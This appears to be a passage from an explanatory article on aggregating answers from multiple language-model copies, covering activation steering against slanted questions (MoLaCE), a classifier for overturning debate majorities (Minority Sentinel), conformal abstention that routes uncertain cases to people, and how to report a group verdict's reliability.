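A slanted question can push every copy in the same direction. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* tries to counter this within a single model. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on pairs of opposed questions, such as what evidence supports the claim that the food additive MSG is harmful and what evidence challenges it. Software can then shift the model's activity along the average difference, in either direction. MoLaCE combines versions of the model shifted by different amounts and weights them according to how the question is slanted.

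One test used questions that invite common misconceptions. Each had a neutral wording and two slanted ones, and a model got credit for a question only if it answered all three versions correctly.

| Model | Unmodified | With MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 20.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 23.0% |

Debates among four copies scored between 0.2 and 12.1 percent on the same measure. Nearly all the debate scores are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that debate was tested on far fewer questions, so the comparison with the unmodified models is more reliable. The researchers say that MoLaCE needs less computation than debate, but that doesn't show whether it beats a vote among ordinary answers using the same total computation.

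MoLaCE gives a model no new facts. At best, it helps the model use knowledge that the wording of the question had suppressed. It can also lower scores. On general knowledge questions, Llama's score across all three wordings fell from 59.0 to 49.9 percent. Because MoLaCE blends the different versions into one answer, the user cannot see whether they conflicted.

### Overturning the majority or declining to decide

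A different way of counting votes can sometimes recover a right answer that the majority rejected. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate for two rounds. The models still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5 percent).

The researchers trained a small statistical program to decide when to choose the minority's answer. It used GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning and records of the debate, such as how often agents had endorsed each side.

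| Rule for two-to-one splits | Errors corrected | Wrong changes | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the minority | 175 | 511 | -19.16 points |
| Let GPT-4o decide | 70 | 94 | -1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.43 points |

The last version needs no model answers beyond those in the debate, so it gains 1.43 points over majority voting with almost the same amount of computation. This gain is probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the program's cutoff for each set of questions using the same predictions that they scored.

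The rule can't correct a unanimous group, because there is no minority answer to choose. In the debates that Batra and colleagues ran, most of the wrong decisions by copies of Qwen and Llama were unanimous, so even a perfect rule could have corrected few of them. More groups would have a minority if the rule were applied to their first answers, but much of the evidence this program uses comes from the debate.

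When agreement is poor evidence, a system can decline to decide. In what Wang and colleagues call conformal social choice, each agent gives a probability for every option, and the software averages these across agents. It then uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff so that the options above it should include the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. If only one option passes the cutoff, the system acts on it. If several do, it sends them to a person.

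After the last round of debate, this procedure flagged 81.9 percent of wrong unanimous verdicts and 31.9 percent of correct ones. About 96 percent of the unflagged unanimous verdicts were correct, compared with 85 percent of all unanimous verdicts, but a person would have had to review the 39 percent that were flagged.

A simpler rule did nearly as well on the same debates. It acted only when the leading option's average probability was at least 95 percent, and it flagged 79.4 percent of wrong unanimous verdicts and 26.8 percent of right ones. The more complex procedure mainly adds a statistical guarantee and a list of plausible options.

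That guarantee holds on average over all questions in a subject, and it doesn't mean the procedure can recognise wrong unanimity. In law, an option needed an average probability of only about 0.3 percent to pass the cutoff, so the procedure flagged 97.5 percent of wrong unanimous verdicts but also 95.9 percent of right ones. In mathematics, an option needed about 26 percent, and the procedure flagged only 11.4 percent of wrong unanimous verdicts. It would also fail to flag copies that are all confident of the same wrong answer.

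### Reporting a group's verdict

Suppose five copies discuss whether a contract lets a tenant leave early. Their developer has also tested them on 200 similar questions with known answers, once with discussion and once with each copy revising its answer alone. A useful report would look like this.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 3 yes, 2 no |
| Final answers | 5 yes, 0 no |
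| Wrong unanimity on test questions | 27 of 200 |
| Wrong unanimous verdicts that began as 3-2 splits | 14 of 40 |
| Effective number of independent voters after discussion | 1.09 |
| Effective number after revising alone | 1.67 |

The last two figures come from the formula for correlated voters. An error correlation of 0.9 after discussion gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.09, and 0.5 in the reflection control gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67. Discussion therefore removed much of the independence that the copies would have kept by revising alone.

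On the test questions, 35 percent of unanimous verdicts with this history were wrong, though with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. Reporting only that five agents agreed unanimously would make the answer sound much more certain than it is. Before relying on the verdict, the developer should read the two initial answers that said no and check the clauses they cited against the contract.
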